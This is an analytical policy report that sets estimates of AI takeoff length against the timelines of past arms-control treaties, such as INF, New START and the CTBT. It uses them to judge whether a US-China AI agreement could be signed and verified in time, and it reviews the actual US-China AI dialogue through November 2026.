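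The *TasteVal* results are some evidence against Naam's view, though they come from set problems, and a company's own research is closer to what a takeoff requires. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are strengthening but not yet self-sustaining, which fits Naam's view better.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This finding is useful for checking claims that the explosion has already begun, but it is weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last. Under Davidson's formula, research doubles in speed only once AI has taken over between about a fifth and a half of it, and shortages of computing power for experiments would raise that share. Even in *AI 2027*, the speedup is only 1.5 times in early 2026 and reaches two times around the end of that year. A company in the early months of a very fast takeoff could therefore also find no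 twofold acceleration. If AI had taken over most coding and progress still had not doubled in speed, that would be much stronger evidence for Naam's side.

Lifland takes slow takeoffs seriously. Without a strong software feedback loop, he expects AI to take a while to get from the level of the best experts to far beyond it. He also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s, which gives his forecasts a long tail. He finds slow takeoffs harder to analyse, and less pressing because people could still do something about them later. Other scenario writers may well feel the same, so fast takeoffs would be overrepresented among published scenarios. A treaty negotiated at ordinary speed has the best chance in a slow takeoff, so published scenarios are a poor guide to the odds of reaching one in time.

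### A late start is different from a long takeoff

Many people described as expecting a slow takeoff actually expect a late one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

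Those dates are for a milestone and imply no particular takeoff length. An expert who answers 2050 might expect takeoff to begin in 2049 and last one year, or to begin in 2035 and last fifteen. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on the question. A 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

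Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Slower growth in computing power would probably delay the start of takeoff more than it would lengthen takeoff itself, because the slowdown would have much longer to accumulate in the years before takeoff. If computing power in Gan's equation doubled every twelve months instead of every six, takeoff would lengthen only from 18 months to about 23.

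Forecasts from people who expect rapid change need the same careful reading. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published a paper on an intelligence explosion with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That forecast is for an early milestone and leaves open whether superintelligence follows in nine months or ten years. But the involvement of senior staff from two leading AI companies makes it harder for governments to dismiss an early start.

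Subtracting one median date from another can also give a badly wrong takeoff length. Lifland's medians were 2032 for the Automated Coder and about 2036 for superintelligence, about four years apart, yet his median takeoff was two years. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and takeoff is equally likely to last one, two or ten years whenever it begins. The median start is 2032 and the median length is two years, but the median of the nine possible end dates is 2038. Subtracting the median dates would give a six-year takeoff, three times the true median.

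For an agreement, when takeoff starts can matter more than how long it lasts. The table shows the months from the start of talks to the end of takeoff in four hypothetical cases. The figures rest on the generous assumption that an agreement could still help until the last day.

| | Takeoff lasts one year | Takeoff lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff starts six months after talks open | 18 months | 42 months |
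| Takeoff starts five years after talks open | 72 months | 96 months |

An agreement that took four years to become verifiable would fail in both top-row cases and succeed in both bottom-row cases. A short takeoff that starts late leaves more time for an agreement than one three times as long that starts early.

A late takeoff helps only if governments use the years before it. If they open talks only once the takeoff has frightened them, as in *AI 2027*, they gain no time from the late start and have even less than the length of the takeoff. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 after a one-year takeoff should therefore favour starting talks early nearly as much as someone who expects it in 2030.

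### Four lengths to test

Takeoff lengths of one year, eighteen months, three years and ten years cover most of the range. Their sources use different milestones, so the table lists the starting and ending milestones for each.

| Test length | Main support | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | *AI 2027*, rounded up from nine months | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
| Eighteen months | AI Futures Project's worked example, also used by Gan | Automated Coder | AI that surpasses top human experts |
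| Three years | Davidson's 2023 median | AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them |
| Ten years | Lifland's 80th percentile | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |

Lifland's odds for the takeoff from Automated Coder to superintelligence are close to Davidson's for his economy-wide takeoff, and both give about a one-in-five chance that takeoff lasts longer than the longest test length. The two forecasts don't independently confirm each other, because the AI Futures Project built on Davidson's work and the milestones differ. Naam's doubts would shift probability towards a takeoff of ten years or more, while a lasting *TasteVal* trend would shift it towards one year.

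## How long did past arms control treaties spend at each stage?

The right side of the inequality, H + W, comes from takeoff forecasts. The closest evidence for the left side, the time to signature (S) and the time from signature to working verification (V), comes from past treaties in which rival governments limited their weapons. Six of these treaties cover most of the range of these times.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy their chemical weapons. New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.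 The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban every nuclear test but has never entered into force.

| Treaty | First serious proposal | Successful talks open | Signature | Entry into force | First on-site inspection | Required reductions complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1954 | 15 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | No inspections | None required |
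| NPT | 17 October 1958 | After 4 December 1961 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | Differs by country | No fixed reductions |
| INF | 18 November 1981 | 12 March 1985 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 | May 1991 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1899 | About 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 1997 | July 2023 |
| New START | 1 April 2009 | 24 April 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | April 2011 | Due by February 2018 |
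| CTBT | 1954 | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | Only after entry into force | None required |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. For both test bans, the first proposal is Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru's call for a legal end to testing, which CTBTO's *Happy Birthday CTBT* dates to 1954. The chemical weapons date comes from an early agreement restricting gas-filled projectiles. The NPT negotiations have no clear start date. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the UN General Assembly called for negotiations in December 1961, three years after Ireland first raised the idea, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't introduce identical drafts until August 1967. The NPT also has no single first inspection, because each country makes its own inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

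The intervals between the dates, in months, are:

| Treaty | Proposal to talks | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Ratifications needed | Entry into force to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | About 110 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3 | No inspections |
| NPT | 38 or more | 79 or less | 20 | 43 | Differs by country |
| INF | 40 | 33 | 5.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 970 | About 148 | 51 | 65 | Under 8 |
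| New START | 0.8 | 11.5 | 10 | 2 | 2.2 |
| CTBT | About 475 | 32 | 360 so far | 44 | Not in force |

### Why some talks took weeks and others took years

The Partial Test Ban took three weeks from the first day of talks to signature. EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed* records that American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text ten days later. They could move this fast because they left out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests therefore removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin.

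Those three weeks came at the end of more than eight years of negotiations, and nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The three governments had tried an informal halt to testing as a first step. According to Salem Press, it lasted less than three years before the Americans and Soviets resumed testing, and a treaty took about two more years. By July 1963 the negotiators knew from experience which demands the other side would refuse.

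The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race because its narrow scope let them keep testing underground. But it reduced fallout and made testing much more expensive for countries that wanted their first bomb. Governments could perhaps sign an AI agreement just as quickly if it exempted whatever is hardest to inspect, but the exempted work might be the most dangerous.

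INF took far longer, mostly because the two sides kept tying it to other disputes. President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both countries give up the missiles entirely. Two years of talks followed before the Soviet Union walked out in November 1983, and there were no INF negotiations in 1984, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. When talks resumed in March 1985, the missiles were part of a package with long-range weapons and space defences. The Soviet Union offered a separate INF deal on 28 February 1987, and the United States presented a draft treaty four days later. The two leaders signed the treaty just over nine months after that.

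The terms they signed were close to Reagan's original offer, but by then American missiles had arrived in Europe and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology* credits both developments with reviving the negotiations. A good draft can therefore go unused for years, although having one saves time once both governments want a deal.

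New START is the fastest of the six treaties with inspections. Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced the goal of a new treaty in London on 1 April 2009, and formal talks opened 23 days later. Both governments wanted a new treaty, and the negotiators could model nearly everything, including inspections, on START, the treaty they were replacing. They still missed their deadline of 5 December 2009, when START expired. According to U.S. Department of Defense dates, New START was signed four months after the expiry and entered into force fourteen months after it.

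The chemical weapons talks lasted about twelve years before negotiators in Geneva adopted a text in September 1992. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1997) called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated, with elaborate verification. Because it was broad and involved many states, its negotiators had far more to settle than those working on a treaty about a few types of missile.

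Most of the CTBT's delay came before substantive negotiations began. The Geneva conference did not create a group on a test ban until 1982, and a dispute over what the group was allowed to do then blocked progress for years, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. After substantive negotiations started in January 1994, the treaty took 32 months to be ready for signature, about as long as INF. Those 32 months exclude the decades before negotiations, and a binding AI agreement is still at that earlier stage because governments have not yet opened negotiations on one.

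### Ratification depends on who has to ratify

Treaties that needed many ratifications took longer to go from signature to entry into force than those that needed few. The three treaties that needed two or three ratifications took two to ten months. The NPT needed 43 and took 20 months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took over four years.

The CTBT needs fewer ratifications than the Chemical Weapons Convention but has waited thirty years to enter into force, because they must come from 44 specific states with nuclear reactors. Any one of these states can block the treaty, and after the last one ratifies, another 180 days must pass. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States as the states whose ratification is still missing. The Chemical Weapons Convention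 could enter into force with ratifications from any 65 states. Two weeks before it did, SIPRI counted 162 signatures and 74 ratifications, so fewer than half of the signatories were enough.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could use the two-party rule. That would put it in the fast group, though the required two-thirds vote in the US Senate is not guaranteed. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban by 80 votes to 19 and INF by 93 to 5, and these margins partly explain why both entered into force within six months. With only five completed treaties, the pattern could be partly due to chance, but it is clear enough how such rules cause delay that the CTBT's looks like a bad one to copy for an urgent agreement.

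### What had to be ready before the inspectors arrived

American and Soviet inspectors started work 30 days after INF entered into force. The treaty already said which sites they could visit and when. Its inspection protocol let them look inside any structure, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Both governments then spent the ratification period getting people and sites ready. A chronology on the website of the Federation of American Scientists gives most of the American side's timetable:

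| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 1987 | A military task force starts planning the inspections |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign; the two sides exchange lists of missiles and sites |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders a new inspection agency |
| 8 February 1988 | The agency's first staff start work |
| 9–12 March 1988 | First technical talks in Moscow |
| 15 April – 9 June 1988 | Mock inspections at 31 American facilities |
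| 1 June 1988 | Entry into force |
| 1 July 1988 | First real inspections |
| 29 August 1988 | Inspectors finish checking the declared sites |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Months, Intense Preparations* describes the agency's first day, when 40 military personnel and two civilians reported to a vacant office in Washington. Less than five months later, their colleagues were inspecting Soviet missile bases. The American teams made 133 inspections in 60 days, and the Soviet teams made 31. The Soviet military had also held mock inspections and built new facilities for the American teams at six of its missile destruction sites.

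A more realistic estimate than 30 days for creating this kind of verification is 16 to 21 months, only one of which came after entry into force. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, but the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspections in principle only in October 1986, nearly 21 months before the first one. The American draft with a full verification system came in March 1987, 16 months before the first inspection.

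The two governments were also still negotiating some of the inspection procedures while inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections in the summer and autumn of 1988. The governments signed the agreement that codified those procedures only in December 1989. American monitors had been stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory since July 1988, but their X-ray system for looking inside cargo did not become operational until March 1990. Inspectors could still count missiles under incomplete rules, but for more than a year and a half the monitors at Votkinsk lacked one of their main tools for checking what left the factory.

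Preparation for New START was similar, though the United States and Russia had less to devise from scratch. They exchanged lists and diagrams of sites in May 2010, nine months before the treaty entered into force, according to a State Department timetable reproduced in Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. The treaty allowed inspections from 60 days after it entered into force, and the first American team reached Russia a week after that, on 13 April 2011.

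The chemical weapons treaty required a new international organisation. According to Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a preparatory commission first met in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The commission set up a provisional secretariat, and its work included writing the detailed operating procedures. Ratification was slow, so the commission had four years. It is unclear whether it needed all four, since nobody could use the inspectorate before April 1997.

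Where verification started quickly, it followed long preparation, much of which could run during negotiation or ratification. This fits the idea that verification starts quickly only when somebody has designed it beforehand, but that is hard to prove because the parties to these six treaties never tried to improvise an inspection system after entry into force. The NPT comes closest, because it left the details to separate agreements, but the start date differed for each country, so it doesn't provide a clean comparison.

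In the inequality, S is 33 months for INF, counted from the opening of the successful talks. V is 7 months if the first inspections count as working verification, or 9 months if verification only worked once inspectors had checked the declared sites. For New START, S is 11.5 months and V is 12 months. The totals are 40 to 42 months for INF and about 24 months for New START. Both treaties covered large, countable objects that inspectors already knew how to recognise. Data centres are harder to inspect in some ways, because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden work.

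### Governments can change the order

The CTBT is unusual among the six treaties because its monitoring stations began operating while ratification stalled. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes its main tasks as building the global monitoring system and promoting ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation credits the commission with detecting all of those tests.

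Those tests were fairly easy to detect because all three governments announced them. A small explosion that a country tried to hide would be harder to detect. The detection claim is also more surprising for the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, because the commission was then only about eighteen months old. Still, although the treaty binds no country, other governments can monitor much of what it would forbid.

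Most of the main nuclear powers also act as if the ban were in force. Russia, Britain and the United States stopped testing in the early 1990s, before the treaty had a text, and China stopped in 1996. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) reports that North Korea, the last country to test, has not done so since 2017. With this treaty, compliance came first, then signature and monitoring, and entry into force may never come. Voluntary restraint has lasted for decades in this case, but the informal testing halt that preceded the Partial Test Ban collapsed in under three years.

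None of the six treaties gave anyone a right to enter another country's sites before it entered into force, although governments could plan, exchange data, monitor remotely and stop the prohibited activity earlier. If verification of an AI agreement depended on visits to data centres and followed the same pattern, it would have to wait for ratification unless governments applied the agreement provisionally.

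### Limits on new weapons work sooner than cuts to old ones

Reductions took longer than inspections. INF banned production and flight tests of the missiles from the first day, but gave each side three years to destroy the ones it already had. Both finished just in time, having eliminated a total of 2,692 missiles by the end of May 1991. New START allowed seven years to get below its caps. Countries took 26 years to destroy their declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

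An AI agreement could ban new training runs above some size from the day it became law, as happened with missile production. It could also require countries to give up existing chips or models, which would be more like destroying missiles. Models are physically much easier to destroy than missiles, but they are also far easier to hide, because a country could secretly keep a copy.

Disputes over compliance can also move slowly, as the INF Treaty shows. Inspection rights lasted until 2001, ten years past the deadline for destroying the missiles. In 2014, after building a case without those inspections, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the United States declared a material breach in December 2018 and withdrew in August 2019, five years after the accusation. Russia never returned to what the United States considered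 compliance.

### The negotiations that failed

Tables like these include only negotiations that produced a treaty, which makes treaties look faster than they are. Leaving out the CTBT, which is still not in force, would have a similar effect on the six treaties here. The other five took an average of 18 months to get from signature to entry into force. Including the CTBT, which has waited 360 months so far, raises the average to 75 months, and each further year it stays out of force adds another two. The median rises only from 10 months to 15, so it is less sensitive to the CTBT, but it also reflects less of the risk that a treaty never enters into force.

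The column for talks has the same problem, because it counts only from the start of the successful round and leaves out earlier failed ones. Diplomats who began missile talks in late 1981 could not know that the successful round would start in 1985. They waited about six years for a signature, more than twice the figure in the table. Any average taken from completed treaties, including Guest's for different classes of agreement, calls for the same caution.

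The Baruch Plan is the best-known failed proposal for a nuclear agreement. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international agency should control and inspect atomic energy, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union's delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons outright instead. The United States was the only country that had any at the time, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, and both kept working on bombs.

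On 20 December, The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reported that the commission had approved the plan in principle and that Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion in protest. Ten days later the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune, in a story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called it "a historic agreement on major principles". If agreement in principle is the measure, the plan succeeded in under seven months.

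Ten governments had agreed to the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union, which it was meant to constrain, had not. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, so it went no further. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The plan failed because of disputes over enforcement and the order of the stages. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishments and wanted the bomb banned first, while the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its weapons.

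The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over 38 months after Baruch presented the plan. Even a successful negotiation might have been too slow to prevent this. If it had taken as long as INF took from the opening of the successful talks to the first inspection, inspectors would have arrived in early October 1949, five weeks after the test.

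## How long would an AI agreement take to sign and bring into force?

Governments have never negotiated a binding limit on AI training, so any estimate of S for an AI agreement has to rely on treaties about other subjects. In 2023, Oliver Guest used such treaties to estimate, for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, that it would take about four years to get from the risk awareness moment to signature. His estimate depends heavily on one group of precedents and applies only if serious talks begin.

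Guest imagined an agreement between the United States and China called CHARTS, short for Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards. It would bar governments and companies from training runs with a high chance of producing powerful AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the rules would rely on indicators such as a run's size or its use of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. Members would accept monitoring mechanisms on chips, on-site inspectors and new institutions to oversee both. They would cooperate to keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement.

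Guest thought an agreement this strict was about 90% likely to need a risk awareness moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely to also need one among the public. One alarmed government might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

### Five classes of precedent

Guest started from the average negotiating times of five classes of past agreement and weighted each class by how relevant he thought it was:

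| Class | Weight | Mean time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, such as New START | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons, such as INF and the NPT | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the NPT to entry into force of the inspection agreement |
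| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted mean is

**0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.54 years**

which Guest rounds to 4.5. The inspection agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute 1.88 of the 4.54 years, or about two fifths. Without them, the other four classes average 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years (this reference's own arithmetic).

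There are good reasons to leave them out. Their times are measured to entry into force, while those of the other four classes are measured only to signature, and Guest estimates the time after signature separately. The countries involved had also already joined the NPT, and many probably felt no urgency about the inspection paperwork. However, this class is the most directly concerned with arranging inspections, and CHARTS would need a lot of them. It may be better evidence about V than about S.

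The classes also overlap, since the fifth is a subset of the fourth and some nuclear treaties appear in more than one class. Guest acknowledges that the overlap makes the data look less varied than they are. Ninety percent of the combined distribution lies between 2.1 and 9.4 years.

### From 4.5 years to four

Guest then adjusted for how AI would differ from his precedents. His largest adjustment was towards a faster agreement, because he expected leaders who feared a catastrophe to negotiate more quickly. The Partial Test Ban, signed nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, fits this expectation, although its negotiators also had years of failed talks to learn from. Fear could also slow governments down if they waited to commit until they knew which safety measures worked best.

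He shortened his estimate by a medium amount for new technology, such as language models that could help negotiators find compromises, and by a small amount for work that advocates could do in advance. He lengthened it slightly because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his precedents, and slightly again because countries seem to have made fewer international agreements since the Cold War. He also measured from an earlier starting point, the risk awareness moment, but expected this to add only months.

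The forecast was four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. Four years is about 12% less than 4.54 years. The same reduction would bring the 3.3-year average to just under three years, so including the inspection agreements adds roughly a year to the forecast.

Guest pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes. A lognormal curve with a median of four years and 90% of its probability between two and eight years gives about a 1% chance of signature within 18 months and a 25% chance within three years. Guest probably didn't mean the edges of his curve to be that precise, but a treaty signed within 18 months would clearly have surprised him.

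### Serious talks might never start

The four-year figure applies only if both sides negotiate in good faith and want an agreement enough that they would eventually reach one unless catastrophe came first. Guest put the chance of such talks at about 40%, assuming that policymakers and the public in both countries had already had their risk awareness moments and that at least ten full-time specialists were pushing hard for the agreement.

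The 40% is the product of two guesses. Guest gave a 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. He kept the first number down because of distrust of China and the loss of useful training runs. He set the second to allow for bargaining failures, such as a refusal to accept adequate verification. He found no data on how often proposed agreements come about, so neither number is based on a historical average.

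Combining the 40% with the lognormal curve gives much lower odds (again this reference's own arithmetic):

| Time since the risk awareness moment | Chance of signature if serious talks happen | Chance of signature overall |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1% | Under 1% |
| 3 years | 25% | 10% |
| 4 years | 50% | 20% |
| 8 years | 95% | 38% |

By Guest's numbers, the two countries will most likely never sign CHARTS, so quoting "about four years" without the 40% makes the forecast sound much more hopeful than it is. Weaker agreements might have a better chance, since he thought governments could justify some limits on training by citing concerns they already had, such as competition with other countries.

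Talks could also skip the first of Guest's two steps. He gave a 50% chance that the most workable format was to start with American allies, and a 30% chance that it was direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Direct talks involve fewer governments, but he expected China to reject a deal that left out American allies able to build advanced AI, such as Britain.

### The months after signature

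Guest gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signing, CHARTS would legally bind its members or they would at least be informally complying with most of it. He had thought less about this number and said two more months of work could move it anywhere between 40% and 80%.

Informal compliance makes the 70% easier to believe. INF and the Partial Test Ban entered into force within six months, but New START took ten months even though it needed only two ratifications. Frightened governments might start complying as soon as they signed, or even during the talks to show good faith. Guest also thought it at least 40% likely that the agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. An American president could conclude an executive agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though a successor might find that easier to abandon than a treaty.

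He assumed that negotiators would work out verification during the talks, but he had not looked at how long past inspection systems took to set up. If six months proved too short, he expected it would be because governments did not trust each other enough to comply before a complicated inspection system was ready. That realistically describes the United States and China, so the 70% is probably more an estimate of legal force and good intentions than of when either side could rely on the other.

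### A second estimate that is not independent

A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre asked whether CHARTS could arrive in time to be useful. Its initial guess was that negotiations might finish within one to two years of a risk awareness moment, especially if governments agreed in principle and settled the details later. The report then adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research, so the two reports are not independent evidence for that figure.

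The first guess is still informative because both numbers could be right for different stages. Two leaders could agree in principle within a year and leave their officials to negotiate for three more.

The Bristol report concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time. That conclusion is now outdated. It relied on a review of forecasts with a median date of 2045 for AI that transforms the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it did not account for Davidson's work on takeoff. The same method would probably give a much lower chance with the AI Futures Project's dates.

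### Plan A stops training first and negotiates afterwards

The governments in *AI 2040* move faster than Guest expected. The scenario's proposed deal, called Plan A, runs roughly as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | An American president decides whether to seek a slowdown |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2030 to 2035 | Companies develop AI up to the level of human experts under joint controls |
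| 2035 | Development pauses at that level |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

A deal in 2029 would have needed a risk awareness moment in 2025 at Guest's median pace, or would need one in 2027 at the fastest pace inside his interval. Plan A avoids this constraint by requiring less at the start. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, and then a long period of negotiation follows. The 2029 deal is therefore closer to an interim pause than to CHARTS, and its first text could be short.

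Axios quotes the scenario's writers as recommending a deal "between all major world powers". Starting with two of them avoids waiting for dozens of ratifications. The two countries would later move their chips into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. The monitoring technology for this would probably take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

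There is a precedent for stopping before an agreement is reached. Countries informally halted nuclear testing before the Partial Test Ban, but that halt collapsed about two years before there was a treaty. A halt to AI training would have to outlast the negotiations. If it did, each month of talks would use up a month of S but also add about a month to H or W, so slow diplomacy would matter much less.

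The AI Futures Project considers Plan A plausible enough to aim for, but the 2029 date is part of a recommendation, so averaging it with Guest's forecast would make no sense.

### Would either government accept it?

One objection to Plan A is that it assumes the political change it needs, since it is written for a president who already wants a slowdown and a Chinese government willing to trade some power for stability. Its defenders say this is deliberate, because someone has to work out the details before the political will appears. The INF Treaty gives them some support, since its final terms were close to an offer made six years earlier.

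Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger does not settle which country comes out ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Those concessions make the deal attractive to China, but Friedman thinks they are also the ones the United States is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better verification cannot fix this, because each side could be certain the other was complying and still dislike the terms.

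Friedman also asks who would set the capability thresholds. This matters little while all new training is banned, because the same rule applies to everyone. It becomes urgent once development resumes, when somebody has to decide which systems are safe enough to build and what happens if American and Chinese experts disagree. Plan A's order of steps postpones that argument until the long negotiation, which gives the two sides time but no procedure for reaching a decision.

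People who favour a slowdown also disagree about what to ban. Plan A lets computing power keep growing and tries to hold back progress in algorithms. One person who worked on the scenario's publication would rather restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow progress in algorithms. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A reader of the launch post wanted to stop researchers from publishing their discoveries, arguing that a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make AI dangerous on modest hardware. The scenario also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which stops development altogether. If people who all favour a slowdown can't settle on one option, American and Chinese negotiators are unlikely to do so in a few weeks.

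Kokotajlo has since changed his preferred order. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. On this view, Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The first step would then need no treaty or Chinese signature. But the United States would have to slow down before getting anything in return, which makes Friedman's objection about American politics harder to answer.

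### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by November 2026

Actual diplomacy has been slower and much less ambitious than Plan A. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes an exchange of views on risks and global governance. Also in 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, until Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments.

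That dialogue took about four months to start. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the talks on 21 September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls them the two countries' first AI dialogue. By comparison, New START went from a presidential announcement to formal negotiations in 23 days.

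After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November 2026". Neither text limits what anyone may build, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

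The US-China channel for AI incidents had no start date, and the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents at home. He thought the two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the system. His example of a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

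Much of this was still unsettled when the leaders met again. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that the Shenzhen summit the following week was meant to advance the dialogue. On 19 November, the day of the summit, the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials were still expected to define the channel's details in the coming days.

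The November meeting produced three public results on AI, all of them vague:

- The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* saw no major breakthrough.
- Trump said the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no content or timetable.
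- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, in remarks that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this.

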